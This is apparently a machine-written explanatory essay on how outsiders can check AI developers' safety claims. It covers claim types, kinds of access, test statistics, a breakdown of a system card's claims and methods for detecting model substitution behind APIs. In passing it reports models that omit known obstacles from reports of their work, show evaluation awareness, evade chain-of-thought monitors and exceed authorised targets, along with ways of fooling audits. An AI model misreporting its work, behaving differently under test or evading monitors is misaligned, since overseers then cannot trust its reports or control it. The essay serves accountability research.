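# Which AI developer safety claims can outsiders check?

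## Safety claims, evidence and kinds of access

Companies that build large AI models regularly tell the public how dangerous those models are and what they are doing about the danger. A safety claim is a factual statement or promise by a developer that bears on how dangerous its models or conduct are. Customers, regulators, investors and the public have to decide how far to rely on such claims, and nearly all of them are outside the company.

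Safety claims fall into four kinds. Outcome claims concern measured behaviour. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new model withstood 99.79% of automated attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in third-party content. Process claims concern something the developer did, such as filtering its training data or running an evaluation before release. Dispositional claims, such as "this model has no hidden goals", concern what a model tends to pursue in situations nobody has yet observed. Counterfactual commitments are promises to act in a stated way if a condition comes true. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A single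 sentence in a company document often mixes two of these kinds.

### The idea of a verifiable claim

In the late 2010s many AI companies published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed shifting attention from principles to verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged using evidence and arguments. A claim qualifies if it is precise enough that some observation could count against it. Mathematical proof is not required, and the achievable certainty varies by claim.

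Brundage and colleagues judged that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the limited information that companies made public. Their list of typical claims shows how much precision matters. It includes "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which someone with the protocols and the usage records could show to be false. It also includes "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", and it is hard to think of a record that would settle that claim. They recommended ten mechanisms to address the problem, including outside audits, bounties for people who find safety flaws, audit trails for high-stakes systems and careful measurement of computing power. They also conceded in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which wrote in its summary of the report that it would be looking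 to adopt several of the mechanisms.

Nearly six years later, the same lead author and a different group published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that users, policymakers, investors and insurers still need reliable ways to check whether promised safeguards exist. It found that most outside evaluators get only the access that any customer has, and that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. It argues that publishing more would not fully solve this, because some of the missing detail is legitimately confidential. The paper proposes a profession of auditors who see confidential material under secure conditions and state how much assurance their work provides.

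Some of these authors work for organisations that already carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the remedy, but other sources support their description of the problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), academics now broadly agree that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny, and companies' secure auditing arrangements still fall short of what is possible. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit entails.

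### Where developers make their claims

Outsiders start with public artifacts, meaning anything a person can inspect without permission, such as a report, a legal filing, a dated web page, a public model interface or downloadable model weights. Developers make most of their safety claims in a few types of document.

A system card is a document published with a model in which the developer reports its safety tests and their results. System cards change after publication, so anyone who plans to check a figure should keep a dated copy of the page. OpenAI, for example, published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had added six entries to its change log by the end of the month. One entry corrected scores on a health benchmark after the company found a misconfiguration in its evaluation. The headline claims usually appear in a company blog post as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), posted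 the same day as the card, opens with the same text.

Risk reports are broader. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some it uses only internally, and that gives its judgement of the overall level of risk. It removes sensitive passages from the public version but promises to acknowledge each removal.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a third type of document, a safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks. Anthropic distinguishes commitments from the goals in its separate safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments", so a missed goal is a different finding from a broken commitment. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, so a checker has to know which one was in force on the date in question.

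A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and risks in filings with a securities regulator, and it can face legal liability for a materially misleading statement. A claim in a filing therefore carries more weight than the same claim in a blog post, though its presence there does not show that it is true.

### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders differ mainly in what they can access. A user has the product and whatever the company publishes. Academics mostly have the same access, plus the time and statistical training to run thousands of queries instead of a dozen. They can also study the internals of models whose weights are free to download. Journalists can also draw on interviews and leaked documents.

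Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sometimes test a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues note that the two government bodies found safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. But the developer usually decides what evaluators see and for how long, under contracts that are rarely public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Paid auditors face a further difficulty because the company they examine may also be their client.

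Unlike all of these, a court can order a company to hand over documents. But litigation generally starts after someone alleges harm, so it is a poor way to check a claim before a model goes on sale.

### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

The usual terms for what a checker can access come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who adapted them from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

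Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, a checker can test whether a model panders to its users' politics by asking it the same policy question many times, sometimes posing as a conservative and sometimes as a liberal, and comparing the answers. If the answers shift to suit the user, the checker has found pandering, but if they do not, the checker knows only that the model did not pander in those conversations.

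White-box access is the ability to inspect or alter a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). Casper and colleagues use the pandering case to show what this adds. The checker can train small classifiers to predict the user's politics from the activations alone. If they all fail, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed answers. The evidence is still not conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed. White-box access also lets a checker fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer had suppressed comes back.

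Documentary access means access to records of training, testing and deployment. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access, and it covers source code, training data, internal test results and similar material. In their example, researchers who audited widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. They could not have located those files by querying the finished models. Documentary access is separate from the other two kinds, so a checker can have it without being able to query the model.

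"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives limited internal information, such as the probability a model assigned to each word it might have produced. A developer can also let auditors run white-box analyses on its own servers without letting them copy the weights, which partly answers the objection that deep access invites theft. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues (2026) list it under outside-the-box access. Because labels vary, when an evaluator reports a given level of access, it is useful to find out what the developer actually provided.

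The time allowed for an evaluation matters as much as the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and the length of the evaluation as three separate quantities, because too little of any one can undermine an evaluation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them gets no further than an auditor with none. He was surely exaggerating, but a checker with four days and a large archive is in a similar position.

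### Repeating a test, running a new one and reviewing the evidence

People use the word "check" for three different activities, and a success in one of them does not carry over to the others.

Repeating a test means running the developer's own procedure again, with the same prompts, model version, settings and judge (the person, word list or model that decides whether a response counts as a refusal or a violation). If the results match, the developer reported its measurement correctly, unless both runs share an error. Repeating a test is a good way to catch mistakes such as the misconfigured health benchmark. It can also expose selective reporting if outsiders still have access to the same model after the developer has replaced it, a condition that Charnock and colleagues stress. Often, though, outsiders lack the materials. OpenAI modelled its main safety benchmark on difficult conversations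 from real use of its products, and privacy alone would make such a test set hard to share.

A new test of the same claim uses fresh prompts, and perhaps a different judge, to check whether the claim holds beyond the developer's chosen conditions. This is the better way to catch a model that does well only on the familiar test, but a mismatch with the developer's result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI ran that benchmark without the filters and other system-level safeguards used in its products, and built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. A user who tries ordinary harmful requests on the public product may well get a higher score, even if neither party made a mistake.

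Reviewing the developer's evidence means reading its prompts, logs, approvals and reasoning, and judging whether they support the conclusion. The reviewer may never use the model. For many process claims this is the only option, because the event is over and nobody can repeat it. In certain cases, Anthropic's policy gives an outside reviewer a risk report with few or no redactions, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. However, a reviewer sees only what the developer recorded and chose to share.

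### Why refuting is easier than confirming

If a developer claims that its model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, one set of working instructions from the model refutes the claim, but no number of refusals can prove it. Suppose a tester sends 300 such requests and the model refuses them all. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still refuse all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at the conventional 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. Even 30,000 such trials would rule out only rates above about 1 in 10,000, which still allows a hundred failures in a million requests.

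Even that calculation overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, whereas attackers choose their requests. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Brundage and colleagues added in 2026 that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. OpenAI amended its Astra card six days after release to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

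Models can also change their behaviour in response to the test itself. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks fixed and changed only who the user appeared to be. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but good results from one kind of tester may not hold for another. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They think claims that a model lacks such a property need evidence from inside the model, but they accept that current methods for reading a model's internals are not mature enough to settle these claims alone.

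A claim that a model *can* do something is easier to confirm than to refute. One success confirms it, but failures prove little, because a better prompt might have worked. Testing a claim about a rate takes many attempts. A single successful attack doesn't refute OpenAI's 99.79% figure, which already allows for about 21 successes in every 10,000 attempts. Refuting it would take a sample large enough to show that the true rate is lower, and a sample of that size could equally support it.

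A refutation can also be less conclusive than the nerve-agent case suggests. The developer can reply that the tester tested an older version of the model, that the safeguards were set differently, or that the instructions would not have worked and so do not count. Whether the counterexample still refutes the claim depends on how precisely the developer worded it.

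## Sorting a developer's statement into claims that can be tested

Developers rarely word their claims with a checker in mind, so the first part of a check happens on paper. It has five steps:

1. Split the statement into single assertions, each of which could be true while the others are false.
2. Ask what would make each assertion false, and use the answer to assign it to one of the four kinds.
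3. Fix the model, the date, the population of cases and the threshold that the assertion refers to.
4. List the public artifacts that could bear on it, and any further access it would take.
5. Write down what result would count against it before looking at any results.

A statement's grammar does not reliably show what kind of claim it makes. Suppose a developer states that its model does not deceive users. If a high rate of deception in a test would make the statement false, it is an outcome claim. If the developer means that the model would not deceive anyone even in untested situations, it is a dispositional claim and needs different evidence.

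Developers often need to specify the variant of a model, not just its name, to make clear what a claim refers to. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking several variants of one OpenAI model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With the full production safeguards on, the model refused every request. An early variant without the biological classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was therefore true of some variants and false of another within the same few weeks.

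An unspecified population or threshold makes a claim just as hard to test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) discusses a New York City law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" result, but they don't specify the statistical model. If there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data, but the rules don't specify how to construct it. They also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Because of these gaps, two honest auditors could reach opposite results on the same tool.

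For the last step, Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, sets a threshold, and rejects the presumption only if the data cross that threshold. Cen and Alur compare this to the burden of proof in law, where whoever wants to overturn a presumption must provide the evidence.

Whether a checker presumes a claim true or false can change the conclusion drawn from the same test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Suppose OpenAI let a checker draw 1,000 fresh requests of the same type, and everyone agreed to read the figure as "at least 91.5%". If the true rate is exactly 91.5%, the checker should see about 915 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 9 (√(1000 × 0.915 × 0.085) ≈ 8.8). Fewer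 than 900 would occur only about 4% of the time, so the checker can write down "fewer than 900" as the result that counts against the claim. A result of 930 or more would be good evidence for the claim, because it would occur at most about 5% of the time if the true rate were 91.5% or lower. A result from 900 to 929 would not be enough to reject the claim if the checker had presumed it true, or to accept it if the checker had presumed it false.

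### Four verdicts

Those ranges match three of the four verdicts that a checker can return on a claim:

- *Confirmed*: the evidence meets a standard that the checker set beforehand, and it would very probably have come out differently if the claim were false.
- *Consistent with the evidence*: the checker looked where a false claim might have shown up and found nothing against it, but a false claim could easily have produced the same result.
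- *Refuted*: the result that the checker had written down as counting against the claim occurred, with the right model and settings.
- *Not checkable with this access*: nothing that the checker could obtain would count either way.

"Consistent with the evidence" is the easiest of these verdicts to overstate. A single polite conversation with a chatbot is consistent with nearly every safety claim about it, so the verdict means little unless the checker also reports how hard the test was. A claim judged "not checkable with this access" may well be true, and someone with more access may be able to settle it. If the claim's wording makes it impossible to check with any level of access, the checker should give that as the reason.

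### OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The company published it on 17 November 2026. The card's safety overview makes seven headline statements, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces and answers one by one. Splitting them gives eleven assertions, in the order of the card:

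| Assertion | Kind | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations that compare these models with its earlier releases | Process | No such runs in the company's records |
| Both models are more capable at cybersecurity tasks than any earlier release | Outcome | An earlier release that does better on the same tasks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework | Outcome | Abilities that fall short of the threshold's definition |
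| No model that OpenAI released earlier met that threshold | Outcome | An earlier release with abilities that reach it |
| Both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests for unwanted conduct by the model itself) | Outcome | Clearly different scores on half or more of them |
| Both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work | Outcome | An equal or lower rate of omission on the same tasks |
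| Resistance to jailbreaks got worse during development | Outcome | Equal or better resistance in the tests concerned |
| OpenAI then adjusted what both models refuse | Process | Records that show no change, or a change to one model only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (telling that it is under test) than GPT-6 Astra | Outcome | No increase in such signs under the same tests |
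| GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) | Outcome | No test in which it evades them more often than GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation (training another model on its outputs) | Process | No change, or weaker protections |

Eight of these are outcome claims and three are process claims. None is a promise, and none describes what the models would do in situations that OpenAI has not tested. Readers will tend to infer that behavior themselves. Someone who learns that the alignment scores barely moved may conclude that the new models are about as trustworthy as the old one. Mowshowitz instead takes the same scores to mean that OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows. Re-running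 the evaluations could not settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the scores.

Several of the claims are imprecise. The headline gives no numbers for "similarly" or "most", so a checker has to find them in the body of the card or propose a reading, such as "within two percentage points on more than half of the evaluations", and report the verdict for that reading only. The claim about refusals names the models but not the product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, customers can use the models in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the developer interface. A model might refuse a request in one of these and answer it in another.

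The qualifier "in some tests" makes the claim almost impossible to refute. A checker could run ten tests of monitor evasion, find no difference between the models, and still not contradict OpenAI. This matters less here because the statement is unflattering, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness. Readers should give almost no weight to a favourable claim with the same qualifier.

Outsiders can test the cybersecurity ranking while the older models remain on sale, but the public versions refuse many cyber requests, so the results would reflect how often each model refuses as well as how capable it is. OpenAI stated in its earlier card for GPT-5.6 that none of the three models in that family reached the self-improvement threshold. That is consistent with GPT-6.2 Astra being the first to reach it, but both judgements are OpenAI's own, and the earlier one covers only one family.

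An outside group, SecureBio, can partly confirm that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November, so it saw the refusals change before launch. However, it saw this only for biology and only for Astra, and it had found a lack of refusals on one benchmark, not a general loss of resistance to jailbreaks. The claim should therefore be rated "consistent with the evidence".

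Outsiders can't check the distillation claim from public artifacts, though someone with records of the protections before and after the change could probably confirm it in an afternoon. They can't check the monitoring claim from public artifacts either, because they would need the models' full written reasoning and the monitors OpenAI ran on it.

### "Safe to deploy" and other wording that nobody can refute

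Suppose a developer replaced all of this with the single sentence "The model is safe to deploy." That sentence implies two process claims, that the company tested the model and that someone with authority approved the release. It also implies an outcome claim, that harmful behaviour was rare enough in those tests, and a dispositional claim, that the model will not start pursuing harmful ends once millions of people use it in ways nobody tested. Many readers will also infer a counterfactual commitment the company never made, that it would withdraw the model if something went badly wrong.

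Settling all of these claims would leave open whether the system is safe, because "safe" includes a judgement that the remaining risk is worth taking. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about that. A measurement can help settle the judgement only if the developer states how much risk is acceptable to it.

Real cards contain milder versions of the same problem. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it had put in place safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Unless the card states how much risk is acceptable, no incident could prove this claim false, because OpenAI could always reply that the incident fell within the risk it had accepted. Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 card as describing "our strongest safeguards yet". That phrase at least makes a comparison, but it does not specify which attacks count, and safeguards can be stronger against one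 attack and weaker against another.

Outsiders can't always check a claim just because it includes a precise number. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra calls the model "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could mean many things. It also reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is a good claim because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. But OpenAI holds the tasks, so nobody outside can repeat the count without its help.

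If a developer's statement is vague, a checker can ask what result would lead the developer to withdraw it. If the developer names one, the checker has a claim to test. If the developer can't or won't, the checker can still test a narrower claim, as long as it reports who chose the narrower wording along with the verdict.

### Whether black-box access is enough

How much access a serious check needs is still disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, for five reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study the parts of a system separately. Their results can mislead, especially if the developer knows the tests and patches the answers to them. Black-box methods for explaining a model's decisions are often unreliable, and they give little help in fixing faults.

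Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, replied on her blog mathbabe in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that instead of guessing at inputs, she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. She agreed that black-box work cannot locate or repair a fault, but she thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. She also does not care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

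Much of this disagreement goes away once the claim is specified. If an employer claims that its hiring tool selected men and women at similar rates last year, O'Neil is right, because the records are enough to check the claim and the tool's weights would add very little. If a developer claims to have removed certain material from its training data, the most direct evidence is the data, and Casper and colleagues themselves list data evaluation as something that needs documentary access. If a developer promises to pause under a certain condition, access to the model matters mainly for finding out whether that condition has been met.

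Cen and Alur take a middle position that fits this sorting fairly well. They want black-box access as a minimum, because developers can get very different models from the same training data or procedure, and only the finished model shows how it behaves. But they accept that black-box access cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors can also use records to decide where to look. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

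Even after the claims are sorted, there is some disagreement about what counts as black-box access. O'Neil defines it broadly, to include historical data that companies hand over or regulators demand. Casper and colleagues would class at least some of that data as documentary access. A member of the public with only a chat window has no such data, and before a launch there is no history of public use to examine.

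Historical data are also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, so the dispute remains open for outcome claims about the worst case. Casper and colleagues note that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then transferred them. For dispositional claims, O'Neil's standard of consistently passing the tests works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that this was a strength of AI audits, because human recruiters can change their behavior for an auditor, whereas a model's answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how it would behave in practice. That argument is hard to defend now that OpenAI itself reports growing signs of evaluation awareness.

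I think O'Neil is also too quick to leave the separate parts of a system to the engineers.

 

A customer who tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its production safeguards would have seen it refuse all of SecureBio's screening-evasion requests. SecureBio found the weakness behind those safeguards only because OpenAI supplied a variant with one layer, the classifiers, switched off. The weakness mattered because attackers may get past the classifiers, and developers may disable them for trusted users. Finding it required more access than customers get, but did not require the model's weights.

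## Establishing which model and safeguards are being tested

The answer a user gets from ChatGPT or a developer interface (API) depends on the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), how long the model reasons, the tools it can use and any filters that inspect the exchange. A published figure applies to one combination of these, and a checker's account may use a different one.

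The tested setup can differ greatly from the one customers use. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys and capabilities at the highest, so neither set of figures directly describes the model at a middle setting. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of one test "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. Ordinary customers get Sol with those safeguards, so they shouldn't expect to reproduce the 48%, and it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether Astra also ran without them. OpenAI also notes that its published exploit-writing results for Astra reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default product.

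The same Anthropic model can come with different safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its consumer app, claude.ai, than through the API with no system prompt, because the app's system prompt includes safety instructions. Anthropic also released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to trusted partners.

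Developers can change a figure after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra launch page. The model's listed hallucination rate began at 4.2%, dropped to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. GPT-5.6 Sol's listed score on an internal cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run. The scaffold can change scores by much more. The creator of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measured 99.9% for Astra with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

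### Recording, pinning and control prompts

A checker should therefore begin by setting up a log that records, for every query, the exact model name the service returns, the date and time, the access route (consumer app, developer API or cloud reseller), the account type, the reasoning setting, the system prompt and any tools.

The next step is to pin a version. Many APIs offer dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as well as general names that the provider can point at a newer model at any time. A dated name is much better, but it fixes only what the provider promises to serve, which may differ from what it actually serves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, faults at Anthropic in August and early September 2025 sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, among other problems, and the company admitted it took too long to notice. At the peak,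 the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record on its status page, has dated entries that a checker can compare with the log.

The product around a model can also change while the API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding tool in 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added a system prompt instruction on 16 April to keep answers short. It had undone all three by 20 April. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through Claude Code on 5 April could have encountered the first two problems, which did not affect the API. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

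Control prompts help the checker detect changes to the model or its safeguards during testing. The checker writes a fixed set before testing and runs it at the start, at intervals and at the end. Some prompts should be harmless, to reveal changes in the model. Others should be close to the limit of what the service allows, because a provider can tighten a filter without changing the answers to harmless prompts. If the control results change partway through, the checker should analyse the data from before and after the change separately.

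The log should also separate blocks by the service from refusals that the model wrote. An error code, an answer that stops mid-sentence or identical wording on every attempt suggests a block. A refusal from the model usually varies in wording and mentions details of the request. None of these signs is conclusive, since a service can also pass a risky request to a second model that writes its own refusal. Counting blocks and refusals together changes the measured rate. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 80% of the rest, customers see 98% of harmful requests fail (1 − 0.10 × 0.20). That result neither contradicts nor confirms a published figure of 90% for the model alone.

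### Detecting a change without the original model

Statistical versions of the control prompt can detect changes that no reader would notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply. The test records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over two batches and calculates how often randomly shuffling results between the batches would produce as large a gap.

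In laboratory trials with ten requests per batch, the method could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers then watched 189 commercial endpoints (specific models at specific providers) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed any.

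Researchers found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring at OpenAI and two in 1.6 endpoint-years at Azure, the Microsoft cloud that resells OpenAI models. If both providers changed their endpoints equally often and the two changes were independent, the chance that both would occur at Azure is about 4% ((1.6/8.5)² ≈ 0.035). This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a reseller's endpoint as interchangeable with the developer's.

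Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later described a method that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two, but even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie.

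The standard check sends each of five such prompts three times. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times on a given prompt a quarter of the time, and on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000. Fifteen short queries can therefore be enough to detect a change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

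Both methods work on closed models because they compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. However, the log-probability test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and the text-only test fails when a provider hides the start of a model's reasoning. More importantly, neither can show that, when monitoring began, the endpoint was serving the model described in the system card.

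### Detecting a substitute with a reference copy

Showing that an endpoint serves a particular model requires something to compare it with. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the main approaches against a provider that saves money by, for example, quantizing the model (storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run).

| Approach | What they tried | Result |
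|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text | 10,000 training samples from each version, original and quantized | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | 500 identity questions per model | Usually the right family, but under 5% success on details such as size; a false system prompt often misled it |
| Compare two sets of answers statistically | 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens | No better than chance when the provider substituted 20% of answers |
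| Run benchmarks | Four standard tests | Original and quantized scores usually close, such as 78.2% and 77.8% for one large Llama model |
| Look for identical text | 100 prompts with randomness off | No exact matches, even with the right model |
| Compare log probabilities | The same model on different hardware and software | The strongest signal, but with some differences between honest copies |

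Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a provider determined to secretly substitute another model. The provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

The rank-based uniformity test is meant to avoid that problem by using ordinary user prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 prompts to the API once each and generate 100 answers per prompt from a trusted local copy of the model. They score every answer by how high its tokens stood among the local model's predictions. For each prompt, they then find where the API's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten in each tenth of the range. A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks depart from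 an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues report detection rates averaged over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% when the provider had secretly added a jailbreaking system prompt, the case closest to a safety claim. It was 39% to 64% for models quantized to 4 bits per weight and 5% to 13% for 8 bits, so passing the test gives little assurance against mild quantization.

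All of this assumes that the auditor has matched the provider's settings. Honest providers choose their own temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), penalties for repetition and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, designed a test that allows for these differences. It needs one answer to each of 200 prompts and a local copy of the claimed model, which scores each answer by how surprising it is:

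*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise of the token at position *t* (the negative log of its probability), *H*ₜ is the average surprise at that position under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance. Answers from the claimed model should mostly have *z* near zero. An undocumented temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, so the auditor first finds the temperature that makes them sum to roughly zero. Answers from a substitute model tend to remain surprising even after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count is higher than genuine copies of the claimed model produce under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

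For short answers from one Qwen model, the threshold was seven, so at least eight of the 200 answers had to stand out for the audit to detect a substitution. When the provider substituted 10% of the answers, or about 20, that happened only 33% of the time if the substitute was the previous release of the same model, but always if it was a DeepSeek model. The detection rate at 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. It was zero in one, where the previous Qwen release gave long answers on its developer's own platform. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

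In the same experiments, Mei and colleagues set the rank-based test's threshold to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and the test then detected none of the 10% substitutions. This suggests that matched settings account for much of the test's earlier success, though an independent comparison would be more convincing because Mei and colleagues adapted the test themselves.

Both tests need the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can use them to check whether a cloud company serves the open model it advertises, but not to check Claude or GPT-6 Astra. For a closed model, an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's API. A difference would be worth reporting, but agreement would show only that both serve much the same model, and the model behind the developer's API may differ from the one in the system card.

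The tests also cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Such a flag may well be useful in auditing a safety claim, because a system prompt can change what a model refuses, but it is not evidence of a different model.

### Models and tests that outsiders cannot reach

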